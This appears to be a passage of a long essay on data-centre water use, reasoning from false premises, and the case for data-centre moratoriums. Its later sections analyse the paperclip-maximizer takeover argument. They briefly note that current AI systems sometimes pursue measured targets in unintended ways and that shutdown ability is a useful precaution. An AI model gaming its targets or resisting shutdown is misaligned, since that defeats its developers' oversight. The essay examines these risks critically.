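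Even a peak figure needs an explanation. Vantage, which is building a data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin, expects to use about 22,000 gallons of water on its busiest day but asked for a capacity of 1.2 million. According to a news report, the larger amount was for cooling, but Vantage told the state it was for firefighting. If Vantage is right, the town may never have to supply most of that water, but it still needs pipes that can carry it. Vantage is paying for the upgrade, which will cost more than $100 million.

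Han and colleagues propose a score for this kind of bargain:

Score = (capacity the developer adds − capacity it is promised) / capacity the town has to spare

Port Washington had just under two million gallons a day of spare capacity. If Vantage had added nothing, the score would have been about −0.6, meaning that one customer had taken about 60% of that capacity. A score below −1 would mean that the town could not supply the data centre. A score of zero or above means that the developer has added at least as much capacity as the town promised it.

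### Saving water by using more electricity

A data centre can avoid most of these problems by cooling with air alone, known as dry cooling, but it then needs more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when air conditioning already raises local demand. The companies report that evaporative cooling saves 25 to 35% of electricity in the hottest weather. If so, a site that draws 100 megawatts with evaporative cooling would need about 133 to 154 megawatts without it.

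Over a whole year the difference is much smaller. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada data centres owned by the same company. The one that mostly avoided evaporation used only 6 to 10% more electricity per unit consumed by its computers. An annual average is therefore a poor guide to the strain on the power grid, just as it is for the waterworks. The 25 to 35% figure deserves some caution because it comes from companies that want towns to supply them with water, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute.

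Dry cooling can also hide a water shortage. When a data centre switches to it because the town has no spare water capacity, people tend to record the centre's water demand as zero, even though the shortage made it use more power.

Neither method is best everywhere. Ren told Willson that companies should use water where there is enough of it and pay the full cost of the supply. A site with both kinds of cooling could also switch between them. On a sunny afternoon in a drought it could use dry cooling, powered by surplus solar electricity, and when the grid is short of electricity it could evaporate water instead.

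### The worry that the evidence supports

The evidence supports a narrower worry than the popular one. On the hottest days, a large data centre can need more water than the local system can spare. Residents may have to pay for new capacity, or lose water capacity their town needs to grow, without being told in time to object. Construction can also damage nearby wells, though the best-known case is still in court.

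The remedy is mostly local planning. Before a council approves a data centre, it can publish the site's highest expected daily water use next to the town's spare capacity. If there is too little, the developer can pay for more, wait until more is available, or use dry cooling if the grid can supply the extra power. The contract should also specify who pays if the data centre closes early. Ren points out that pipes last 50 or 60 years, while a data centre is designed for only 15 or 20, so households could spend decades paying for capacity that nobody needs. Testing nearby wells before digging starts would be cheap by comparison, and would have made the Newton County dispute much easier to settle.

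In the popular version of the worry, the remedy is to use chatbots less, which does almost nothing for any of these problems. Skipping a prompt saves a few drops of water, probably in another state and perhaps in winter. The town that hosts the data centre still has to keep the promised capacity ready for the hottest day in August.

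## How a false premise can still lead to a sound conclusion

A person who believes that every prompt uses a bottle of water may still be right to ask hard questions about the data centre planned next door. Philosophers have studied how someone can reason from a falsehood to a correct conclusion. In *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005), Ted Warfield describes a speaker who counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and he counted them twice. Warfield thinks the speaker still knows that he has enough handouts, although the traditional view is that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a premise they don't know to be true.

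Despite the miscount, the speaker is right to conclude that he has enough handouts, because he has far more than he needs. By his own count he has 47 extra, so he would have to miss 48 people before anyone went without. If he had brought only 53, there would still have been enough for the 52 people there, but only because he happened to count one too many rather than one too few.

Bernecker (2022), in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Risto Hilpinen. A mother reads her son's temperature as 40°C and concludes that he has a fever, since anything above 37°C counts as one. The thermometer reads 0.8 degrees too high, but she is right, because his real temperature of 39.2°C is still more than two degrees above the threshold. On another day the same thermometer reads 37.7°C when the boy is at 36.9°C, and she wrongly concludes that he has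 a fever. The same error makes her conclusion false this time because his real temperature is just below the threshold.

### The truth nearby

Peter Klein's *Useful False Beliefs* (2008) tries to say exactly when a false belief can lead to knowledge. *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood* (Rodrigues, 2017) sets out Klein's conditions. The person must have good reason to hold the false belief and must reach the conclusion through it. The false belief must also entail a truth that would justify the conclusion by itself, and the evidence for the false belief must justify that truth as well. For example, the false belief that there are 53 people in the room entails that there are fewer than 60, which is true and enough to show that 100 handouts will do. Klein holds that the speaker can know this conclusion even if he never thought of that truth, because it was available to him.

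Another of Klein's examples involves a much bigger mistake than taking 52 for 53. Virginia's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she concludes that there will be presents on Christmas morning. Her premise is false, but it entails that somebody will put presents under the tree, which is true, and her conclusion doesn't depend on who does it. If she had concluded that there would be hoofprints on the roof, the true part of her belief wouldn't have supported that conclusion.

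Klein's critics reply that the knowledge comes entirely from the nearby truth. In *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, Montminy (2014) imagines a man who wakes from a nap with no idea how long he has slept. His watch, which sets itself by radio from an atomic clock, reads 2:58, so he concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. It is really 2:56. Montminy asks what the man could still conclude if he learned that it wasn't exactly 2:58. If he knows that a watch like his is usually close even when it is wrong, he can conclude that it is about three o'clock and that he isn't late. If he has no idea what the watch does when it loses the signal, he has lost his only reason for thinking he is on time. Montminy thinks that in this second case the man never knew he was on time.

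Rodrigues asks Klein whether the speaker has an unspoken belief that there are fewer than 60 people in the room. If he doesn't, it is hard to see how that truth supports his conclusion. If he does, he no longer needs the false count.

Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, suggest that a sensible speaker doesn't rely on the exact number. He knows that his count came to 53 and that his counts of a room like this are usually right to within about five people. Both premises are true, and together they show that there are fewer than 100 people.

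Some philosophers doubt that a truth can always replace the false premise. In *Knowledge from Blindspots*, Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl argue that a false premise can sometimes be essential. Their cases depend on blindspots, which are roughly claims that a particular person could not know even if they were true. The argument therefore has little bearing on ordinary counting and measuring.

Hofmann and Kohl's account is the most useful for anyone reading statistics, because it requires people to know how wrong their source tends to be. Someone counting the people in a room might be off by a few. One published figure for a data centre's water use can be 13 times another only because each author chose to include different things, and a confusion over units made one figure in *Empire of AI* wrong by a factor of a thousand. A reader who knows this can still use such figures, but only for conclusions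 that would hold even if the figures were far off.

### Two questions to ask

The two sides disagree about whether to call the result knowledge, but both look for a truth near the falsehood. A town council could do the same by asking two questions about a premise that turns out to be false:

1. Is the error smaller than the margin the conclusion needs?
2. Is there a true premise that supports the same conclusion?

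When a premise is only slightly wrong, a rougher version of it is usually true. An example from Bernecker shows why this is still worth checking. Smith and Jones are competing for a job. Smith hears that Jones will get it, and he counts ten coins in Jones's pocket. Allowing for a miscount of one either way, he concludes that whoever gets the job has between nine and eleven coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have nine coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true, but only by luck. Although ten is only one away from nine, his false premise was about who would get the job, and no rougher version of it was true.

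When the error is too large, a different premise may still support the conclusion. But somebody must have evidence for that premise. Otherwise, people could defend any claim by hoping that a good reason will turn up later.

Suppose a town's waterworks can spare one million gallons a day in the hottest week of summer. The local paper reports that a proposed data centre will use three million gallons a day at its peak, but the reporter has misread the permit, and the real figure is 800,000.

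One reader concludes that the site needs planning. Suppose any customer needs planning if it would take more than a tenth of the town's spare capacity, or 100,000 gallons. The conclusion would fail only if the paper's figure were at least 2.9 million gallons too high, and the actual error is smaller. The conclusion also follows from a true premise, that the data centre would take 80% of the spare capacity.

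Another reader concludes that the site will dry out the town. This would require a peak of more than one million gallons, so the conclusion fails if the paper's figure is too high by two million or more. The error is slightly larger than two million, and the true figure gives the reader no other reason to expect a shortage.

Suppose an old pump fails before the data centre opens, and the taps run dry. The second reader was right to expect a shortage, but only in the way Smith was right about the coins. If the town had heeded his warning and blocked the data centre, the pump would still have failed.

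### The same error, different conclusions

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water per email is too inaccurate to justify cutting down, but it is accurate enough to show that a hamburger uses more water than a day's emails. At the Washington Post's figure of 519 millilitres, a person who writes 50 emails a day with a chatbot would use about 26 litres, or roughly four flushes of a modern toilet, and might reasonably decide to cut down. Google's measurements suggest about 0.9 millilitres a prompt, including the water used by power stations, so 50 prompts use about three tablespoons, and the reason for cutting down disappears. A burger takes about 80 litres of water from rivers, lakes and wells, as much as 150 emails even at half a litre each.

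In Newton County, Georgia, people who had heard only about the muddy wells might have concluded that the county should be careful about approving more data centres. If they thought Meta had drained the wells to cool its computers, they were wrong. But the county's projected water deficit supports the same conclusion, and would even if the wells had stayed clear.

Montminy's question about the watch is a good way to find out whether someone already has a second reason of this kind. We could tell a campaigner that a prompt uses only a few drops of water, then ask what follows for the local data centre. One campaigner might reply that the town still has no spare water capacity in August. Another might have no answer, or might come up with a new argument on the spot. That argument could be good, but nobody has checked it yet, and the campaigner's confidence in the old figure is no reason to trust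 it.

With the paperclip argument, the margins are in probabilities. Suppose somebody thinks that each of its four "probably" premises has an 85% chance of being true, given the ones before it:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 52%

That combined probability barely justifies calling catastrophe the "default outcome", if the phrase means more likely than not. Lowering any one of the four premises to 80% reduces it to 49%. Nobody can estimate to within five percentage points how likely a future machine's goal is to leave out human welfare, so this conclusion has almost no room for error. The conclusion that the chance of catastrophe is at least one in a thousand has far more, because it would still hold if all four premises fell to 18%.

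The answer to the second question also depends on the conclusion. The machine in the paperclip story pursues one alien goal for ever, and current AI systems show little sign of that. But they do sometimes pursue a measured target in ways their developers never wanted. This true premise supports checking how an agent got its result as well as whether the result is correct. It does not show that such an agent would take over the world's resources. To show that, a defender of the argument has to bring back the unlimited goal or find another reason the agent would not stop.

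People who retreat to a weaker conclusion should accept a weaker remedy too. A council that has shown that a site needs planning has a reason to ask for its peak water use, and perhaps to make the developer pay for a bigger water main, but it hasn't yet shown that it should ban the site. Evidence for planning isn't evidence for a ban, though people may be tempted to treat it that way by arguing for the ban when nobody objects and only for planning when somebody does.

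### Falsehoods that everyone knows about

All these people made mistakes, but scientists also use false premises on purpose. One of the first calculations in school physics is how quickly an object speeds up as it slides down a slope with no friction. No such slope exists. With friction, the calculation has an extra term:

Without friction: acceleration = g × sin θ

With friction: acceleration = g × (sin θ − μ × cos θ)

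Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, θ is the angle of the slope, and μ measures how strongly the two surfaces grip each other. On a slope of 30 degrees, the simple formula gives 4.9. For a sledge on ice, μ might be 0.02, and the full formula gives 4.7, so ignoring friction makes little difference. For a sofa on a carpeted ramp, μ might be 0.6, and the result is slightly negative, which means a sofa at rest stays where it is. The simple formula won't mislead anyone who knows it leaves out friction and has some idea of when friction matters.

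Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017). She insists that they are "not mere heuristics", because they are part of how scientists understand the world. In *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods* (2019), she objects that Klein treats reasoning from a falsehood as a defect, though not a fatal one. She thinks it can be a strength, because it lets people set aside irrelevant complications that would hide the connection between their evidence and their conclusion. For example, a biologist who treats a population as infinitely large can study how genes spread without allowing for chance.

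The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Elgin's *True Enough* raises the question "true enough for what?" Elgin answers that it depends on the purpose. An economist can explain overall car sales by treating each buyer as perfectly rational, because people's quirks cancel out across the market. A psychologist studying why teenage boys like flashy cars can't do this, because the quirks are what she wants to explain.

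Users also need to know which features of a model to ignore. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, notes that diagrams of the earth's orbit usually show an obvious oval, although the real orbit is almost a circle. The exaggeration helps people see that the orbit is an ellipse. But a pupil who takes the drawing literally might wrongly conclude that summer comes when the earth is nearest the sun. The earth is nearest in early January.

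The paperclip story exaggerates by giving the machine a single goal, no scruples and no serious rivals. This makes it easy to see that a machine could be brilliant at reaching a worthless goal, a conclusion that holds even though real systems are messier. But scruples and rivals do matter when people use the story to predict a catastrophe. The story can't show whether a real machine would care enough about people to leave them alone, because it assumes a machine without that concern.

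Whether the paperclip story misleads depends partly on the audience. People who write about AI risk can treat it much like the frictionless slope in a physics problem, because they know nobody expects actual paperclips. Even they disagree about which other parts to take seriously, such as whether the machine followed a bad instruction or learned the wrong goal. People who see the story in a headline have less to go on. Some will take it as a forecast, and others will dismiss the whole subject because the forecast sounds absurd. A sentence or two on what the story leaves out and what it is meant to show would help both groups.

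Knowing that the paperclips are made up may not be enough to avoid being misled. Elgin thinks thought experiments have an advantage over laboratory experiments because no unwanted factor can interfere. The reviewer is not convinced, because a thought experiment also relies on assumptions, many of them unstated, that can be just as misleading. The paperclip story assumes that one machine gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. A reader could laugh at the paperclips and still accept that assumption without noticing.

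The claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water can't be defended as an idealisation, because people who repeat it generally believe that somebody measured it. A campaigner who knows the figure is wrong, but uses it because it leads people towards a good conclusion, isn't idealising either. Unlike a physics class that has been told to ignore friction, the campaigner's listeners don't know that anything has been left out.

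### The smell theory and London's sewers

People can also get good advice from an explanation that is wrong about causes. One of Klein's examples is an astronomer who believes, as Ptolemy did, that the sun and planets go round the earth. Ptolemy's system predicts fairly well where the planets will appear in the sky, so the astronomer can use it to decide where to look, though not to send a spacecraft to one of them.

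Victorian London is a more serious example. In the 1840s, many British doctors and officials believed that diseases such as cholera came from miasma, the foul air from rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick, who led the campaign for better drains, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that "all smell is, if it be intense, immediate acute disease". People catch cholera by swallowing bacteria, often in water contaminated with the sewage of infected people.

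The cesspools under London's houses stank, so officials had householders connect their drains to the sewers, which emptied into the Thames. Several companies pumped drinking water from the same river. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849. The new policy very probably helped the disease spread, but didn't introduce it, since cholera had already struck the city in 1832.

In 1854 John Snow, a London doctor, found a way to test whether cholera spread through bad air or dirty water. In parts of south London, two water companies supplied houses in the same streets. Southwark and Vauxhall took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of the city's sewage, while Lambeth had moved its intake upstream two years earlier. Neighbours breathed the same air whichever company they used. In the first seven weeks of that summer's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people for every 10,000 houses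 that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, and 37 for every 10,000 that Lambeth supplied.

Most officials still believed in miasma, the theory that foul air caused disease. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that staff at Parliament hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime to keep the smell out. Within weeks, Parliament approved the money and powers for a new sewer system. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed it to catch sewage before it reached the river in central London and carry it miles downstream. The politicians wanted to get rid of the smell, but the sewers also kept much of the sewage away from drinking water. When cholera returned in 1866, most of the deaths were in the East End, where the new system was unfinished and a water company had let dirty river water into its supply.

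The two explanations gave the same advice on some measures and different advice on others:

| Measure | If foul air spreads cholera | If dirty water spreads cholera |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying cesspools into the Thames | Helps | Does harm |
| Carrying sewage far downstream | Helps | Helps |
| Hanging up treated curtains | Helps | Makes no difference |
| Moving a water intake upstream | Makes little difference | Helps |

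A believer in miasma had as much reason to support the first measure as the second. The miasma theory was false, but it was close to a true premise, that sewage made people ill. That premise supported moving sewage away from people but didn't establish where it should go.

A false explanation leads to a good decision only when it happens to support the same action as the true one. For example, a child who believes in Santa might write to him to ask for a bicycle. The letter works if her parents read it, but not if she sends it up the chimney when nobody is looking.

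This is hard to apply in advance, because no one can tell where a wrong account agrees with the right one without already knowing the right one. But people can often see where two rival accounts disagree and look for evidence there, as Snow did. They can also act on what the accounts agree about before settling which is right.

The problem with data centres may be how much water they use in a year, or how much they demand from the waterworks in the hottest week. In either case, it helps to cool the computers with treated sewage instead of drinking water. Evaporating water only on the hottest days cuts the yearly total but does little to reduce peak demand, so it helps mainly if the yearly total is the problem.

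Both readings of the paperclip story also support some of the same precautions. Being able to switch a machine off helps whether it has followed a foolish order or learned the wrong goal, while writing better orders helps only in the first case.

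## When a doubtful warning justifies action

Burnt toast sets off far more smoke alarms than house fires do, but the alarms are still worth having because a missed fire can kill someone, which is much worse than a minute of noise. A good alarm therefore has to be sensitive enough to go off often when there is no fire. If ignoring a worry about AI could likewise do far more harm than acting on it needlessly, showing that the worry is probably false isn't enough to dismiss it.

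The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke-detector principle, and uses it to explain why the body's defences, such as vomiting and panic, so often seem excessive. In one of his examples, a person on the savannah hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 200 calories, and a mauling does harm equivalent to losing 20,000, so it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Someone who runs when the chance is exactly 1% will run unnecessarily 99 times out of 100.

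Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle applied the idea to human judgement in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). Their error management theory holds that where one mistake did our ancestors more harm than the opposite mistake, natural selection favoured minds biased towards the less harmful one. For example, people tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is, which gives them a little more time to get out of the way. The theory also predicts overconfidence where trying risks little and success brings a large benefit, which explains the "optimist" in the title.

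This may help explain why people readily accept alarming claims about AI, but it isn't evidence that they are right to. Our ancestors' instincts developed in response to dangers like lions and bad meat, and a mistake about data centres may have quite different consequences.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in a critique of the theory that leaning towards caution doesn't require a false belief. The person on the savannah can run while thinking there is almost certainly no lion. In the same way, a campaigner can ask for a precaution and admit that the danger is unlikely. Someone who exaggerates the chance of a disaster because it would be terrible, and then multiplies that chance by how terrible it would be, has counted its severity twice.

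### How likely is likely enough?

Whether to act depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if it is real and nobody acts.
- r is the share of that loss that the remedy would prevent.
- C is the cost of the remedy, which people pay whether or not the danger is real.

Without the remedy, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C and still face whatever part of the loss the remedy doesn't prevent:

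C + p × (1 − r) × L

The remedy is worthwhile when this second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a remedy costs 1, the possible loss is 100, and the remedy would prevent half of it. The remedy is worth buying if the probability of the danger is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Someone who puts that probability at 5% should act, even though they are 95% sure the money will be wasted.

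Now suppose the remedy prevents only 0.5% of the loss, so r is 0.005. The threshold rises to 1 / (0.005 × 100), or 200%. No probability can be that high, so even people certain of the danger shouldn't pay for this remedy, because they would spend 1 to save 0.5.

An error in L can be just as serious. If the true loss in the first example is 0.1 instead of 100, a factor of 1,000, the threshold rises from 2% to 2,000% and the remedy is a waste of money. But if people had put the loss at a million and it was really a thousand, the threshold would rise from 0.0002% to 0.2%, and someone who put the probability of the danger at 5% should still act. Karen Hao's thousandfold error about Cerrillos was of this second kind, because even the corrected figure is large enough to justify asking questions.

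There is often a cheaper option than acting at once. When a smoke alarm goes off, most people look in the kitchen before they call the fire brigade. Suppose the danger in the first example has a probability of 1.5%, just too low to justify the remedy, but a completely reliable check costs 0.1. If the check finds the danger, people pay 1 to save 50, and otherwise they pay nothing more:

1.5% × (50 − 1) − 0.1 ≈ 0.64

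The warning justifies a check, but not adopting the remedy without one. Checking first works only if there is time, and some people who worry about superintelligence think there won't be.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. People who couldn't recover from losing 100 may reasonably pay more than the rule recommends to avoid that risk, which is why they buy insurance. C also has to include all losses from a false alarm, including any loss of trust in the next warning.

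### A town's waterworks

With water, the possible loss is usually local and modest, so the cost of the remedy matters a great deal. Imagine a town that would lose $10 million if a new data centre needed more water than the town could deliver in a heatwave. All the figures here are invented:

| Remedy | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its peak use and the council plans for it | $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
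| The council bans the data centre and gives up its taxes | $20 million | 1 | 200% |
| Residents give up chatbots | $1,000 | 0.000001 | 10,000% |

A council that thought there was a 5% chance of trouble should ask for the report and reject the ban. The ban would make more sense in a town with more to lose. If the loss were $100 million, the threshold for a ban would fall to a 20% chance of trouble, and the chance might easily be higher than that in a town with no spare water. Giving up chatbots is a small sacrifice, but it isn't justified in either town because it would prevent almost none of the loss.

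A temporary ban can serve partly to give officials time to check a doubtful warning. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in the United States. According to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, it gives officials up to a year to work out how to measure the centres' effects, including their demand for water and electricity. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and bring residents and companies together. If officials do nothing during the year, the state will have delayed construction without learning whether the warning was right.

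### When the loss is enormous

The catastrophe in the paperclip story would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people. If each of the argument's four "probably" premises has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, and a remedy that halved it would save an average of about 250 million lives. If the chance were one in a thousand, the remedy would still save an average of four million, so doubts about the premises hardly weaken the case for a remedy that works.

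Critics call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky introduced the name in 2007 with a story about a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you give him five dollars. Suppose you give his story one chance in a trillion and he threatens a trillion trillion people. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is then a trillion, so the five dollars seems worth paying. If you become more sceptical, he can threaten more people. In Bostrom's version, the mugger has forgotten his gun and persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a big enough reward.

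If L grows and nothing else changes, the formula's threshold falls towards zero, so anyone who can describe a big enough disaster can justify almost any demand. The objection is that people who worry about superintelligence are doing this.

One reply is that the probability isn't tiny. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill for a national ban, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10% to 20% chance" that AI wipes us out. If engineers gave a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing and the council closed it, nobody would call that a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky himself has rejected arguments for reducing AI risk that multiply a tiny probability by vast stakes, because he thinks the danger is likely.

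Hinton's figure is a judgement, though, and there are no past superintelligences to check it against. People who find it far too high may still hear that even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify action. The mugging objection then becomes a good one, because the argument no longer depends on any evidence about AI.

Other replies try to stop the mugger without giving up on rare dangers:

**Bigger threats deserve less belief.** The mugger can name any number he likes, and a larger one isn't evidence that he can carry out the threat. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so the chance that you are one of them should shrink as the number grows. This argument works well against a magician who threatens a trillion trillion people, but it is less persuasive against a danger to eight billion, because governments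 with nuclear weapons already make decisions on that scale.

Ignoring very small chances can be a mistake when the risk is repeated. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in ten thousand as zero, since a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and doesn't worry about it. The chance of dying on any one car journey is much smaller than that, but wearing a seat belt is still sensible because the risk over a lifetime of journeys is substantial.

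One response is to put a limit on L, the loss any outcome can count for, so that the mugger can't keep raising the threatened loss forever. But someone near the limit would hardly care whether a disaster killed ten billion people or twenty billion. A limit high enough to count the loss of all eight billion people alive today barely weakens the case for preventing an AI catastrophe. It mainly affects arguments that count everyone who might live in the distant future.

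Suppose a second mugger, as hard to believe as the first, threatens to kill just as many people if you *do* pay. Together, the threats give you no reason to pay or to refuse, however many people would die. The risk of an AI catastrophe can likewise give no reason for or against a remedy that seems about as likely to raise that risk as to lower it.

### How much danger a ban removes

People argue much more about the probability and severity of an AI catastrophe than about r, the share of the danger that a given remedy would remove. For a ban on data centres, r may be very small. According to Masley, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. That estimate assumes that none of the blocked data centres is built elsewhere, which Masley considers "pretty unrealistic", so the true delay could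 be even shorter.

A delay of 5 to 10 hours is about 0.06 to 0.11% of a year. If we assume, generously, that a full year's delay would remove the whole danger and that shorter delays help in proportion, r is between 0.0006 and 0.0011. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the ban would save an average of roughly half a million to nearly a million lives, making it one of the best laws any state has passed.

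That result is a reason to doubt the assumptions. One more afternoon wouldn't let safety researchers complete a thousandth of a year's work on controlling superintelligence, and even if it did, a thousandth of the work might remove none of the danger. The ban could also do harm. Masley points out that restrictions on new data centres mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while companies keep training new models. The public would then know less about what the models can do. Restrictions could also push companies to build abroad or spread their computers over many smaller sites, which would make dangerous training harder to monitor.

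If r might just as easily be −0.001 as 0.001, the ban might cause as many deaths as it prevents. A very large L doesn't help, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit. The seat belt, by contrast, makes only a tiny difference on any one journey, but there is very good evidence that it reduces the risk.

The ban does so little partly because it doesn't affect the campuses where the most advanced models are trained. There are perhaps a dozen of these, and Masley knows of no local or state ban that has blocked one. Developers can also move to another state. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, which is much less sympathetic to bans, also predicts that if one state won't build data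 centres, another will.

Developers find it harder to avoid restrictions by moving as more states impose them. Peter Gardett, who runs an energy research firm, told the news site Heatmap that large data centres were heading for a band of states from West Texas to Georgia. But in August 2026, while New York's moratorium was in force, the governor of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state had finished an audit (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026), so developers turned away from New York could not readily move to Texas.

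### Would a national ban be different?

A national ban would stop developers from moving between states, which is one of the AI Now Institute's main arguments for it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in 2026. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong post that opposes the bill, estimates that a full year without construction might delay the most advanced AI by "a matter of months".

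If that means two months, the delay would be about 150 to 300 times Narayanan's estimate for one state. Closing the escape routes can't explain the difference, because Narayanan already assumed that nobody would use them. Even if each of the fifty states added 5 to 10 hours, the total would be only 10 to 21 days.

There are at least two ways to reconcile the estimates. Narayanan may have had in mind a state with few planned data centres, in which case a ban in Texas or Virginia would cause a much longer delay. Or a national ban may cause a longer delay than all the state bans added together. A company that loses a few sites can protect its training by giving its users less computing power, but a national ban might leave it with too little to spare. Otherwise, the estimates, neither of which is a measurement, differ on how much new buildings matter to AI progress.

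Even a delay of months would help only if somebody used it. The LessWrong post asks what Sanders plans to do with the extra time, and notes that existing data centres would keep running while companies put their money into better research or new power supplies. One reader worries that when the ban ends, companies with better methods might suddenly get much more computing power, and their systems could become dangerous faster than anyone learned to control them. The post accepts that a pause of 6 to 12 months might turn out well, for example by leaving the most important decisions to a more competent president.

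The biggest difficulty is that a ban in the United States alone wouldn't slow other countries, such as China. The post therefore argues for an international treaty against developing superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring the computing power in data centres. Masley thinks he could be wrong about the backlash, mainly if it leads to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls that limit China's ability to catch up. He says that combination might be good policy, but he isn't sure.

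David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who wants to stop AI development, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI is possible but means targeting the chips. This fits the danger better than targeting the buildings. A developer can put up the same building in another county or country, but it can't train an advanced model there without advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make.

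A national ban would also do more harm than a ban aimed at the danger alone. AI accounted for about a quarter of the work that data centres did in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. The Sanders bill covers sites that develop AI models at scale, as well as any site that uses more than 20 megawatts and supplies at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of computers. Some ordinary business and cloud data centres meet that second description, so the ban could also hold back online banking and film streaming. This harm would be worth accepting if the ban removed even a modest part of a 10% chance of extinction, but it is hard to justify if nobody can say whether the ban would reduce the danger at all.

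The idea is politically possible. In Heatmap's May 2026 poll of 4,118 registered voters, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national halt to new data centres. A bill with that much support could be rewritten to cover chips or training, which would give its supporters a stronger argument that it reduces the danger from AI.

### Precautions carry risks too

When the danger is serious, some people would rather not estimate these numbers and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. Governments agreed to a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the decision rule, since a measure can't be cost-effective if it prevents almost none of the damage. Under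 stronger forms, an activity may not go ahead until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is useless as a guide, because precautions carry risks too. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe, some patients whom the drug could have saved will die. The strong form forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

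After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors as a precaution and replaced much of their output with imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating, and that the cold caused more than a thousand extra deaths by 2014.

Defenders of the principle can limit it to cases where its implications are clear. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggests using it only when nobody can give reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and people would care relatively little about the benefits they gave up. Superintelligence plausibly meets the first two conditions. The third is much harder to meet, because superintelligence might cure diseases, and many people care a great deal about that. Refusing to build it might also lead to an unacceptable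 outcome, if Bostrom was right that it could help against other threats.

A town worried about its water rarely needs the precautionary principle, because it can check a data centre's peak use against its own spare capacity. But Sunstein's warning that precautions can create risks of their own still applies. If a town on Lake Michigan turns a data centre away to protect its pipes, when a bigger water main might have been enough, the developer may build in Arizona instead and draw the water from a desert.

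## What people object to when they object to water use

If residents oppose a data centre because of its water use, the developer can address their objection by cooling the building with treated sewage or dry air. But if they talk about water because they are uneasy about AI, they will probably oppose the building anyway. People who follow the subject disagree about which motive is more common.

Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, said in Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* that worry about water is mostly a "substitute" for people's unease about a fast-changing industry. She also warned that national totals can hide local effects, so she does think water is sometimes a problem. In *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, Bove (2026) quotes Miquel Vila, an analyst who tracks opposition to data centres, as saying of opponents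 who have none nearby, "What they oppose is AI."

Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks people choose to criticise AI's water use partly because it is what political scientists call a "valence issue", something nearly everyone supports, such as clean water, or opposes, such as crime. Critics who object to AI over copyright or jobs may have to argue about fair use or productivity, but nobody defends wasting clean water. The criticism also takes no technical knowledge, and water is easier to picture than a kilowatt. Romero thinks correcting the figures won't change minds, because the criticism lets people show that they are on the right side.

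He offers no survey data for this, and one step in his argument is weak. He takes the survival of the water worry as a sign that its believers are immune to facts, but he also says he has seen no posts about Karen Hao's correction outside his own circles, so many believers may never have heard it.

Masley thinks most opponents mean what they say about water, power and bills. He admits this would be convenient for him, since he writes about those claims, and that he "could be getting this one pretty wrong". He thinks years of alarming news stories convinced people that data centres harm the towns around them, and then developers started building many more.

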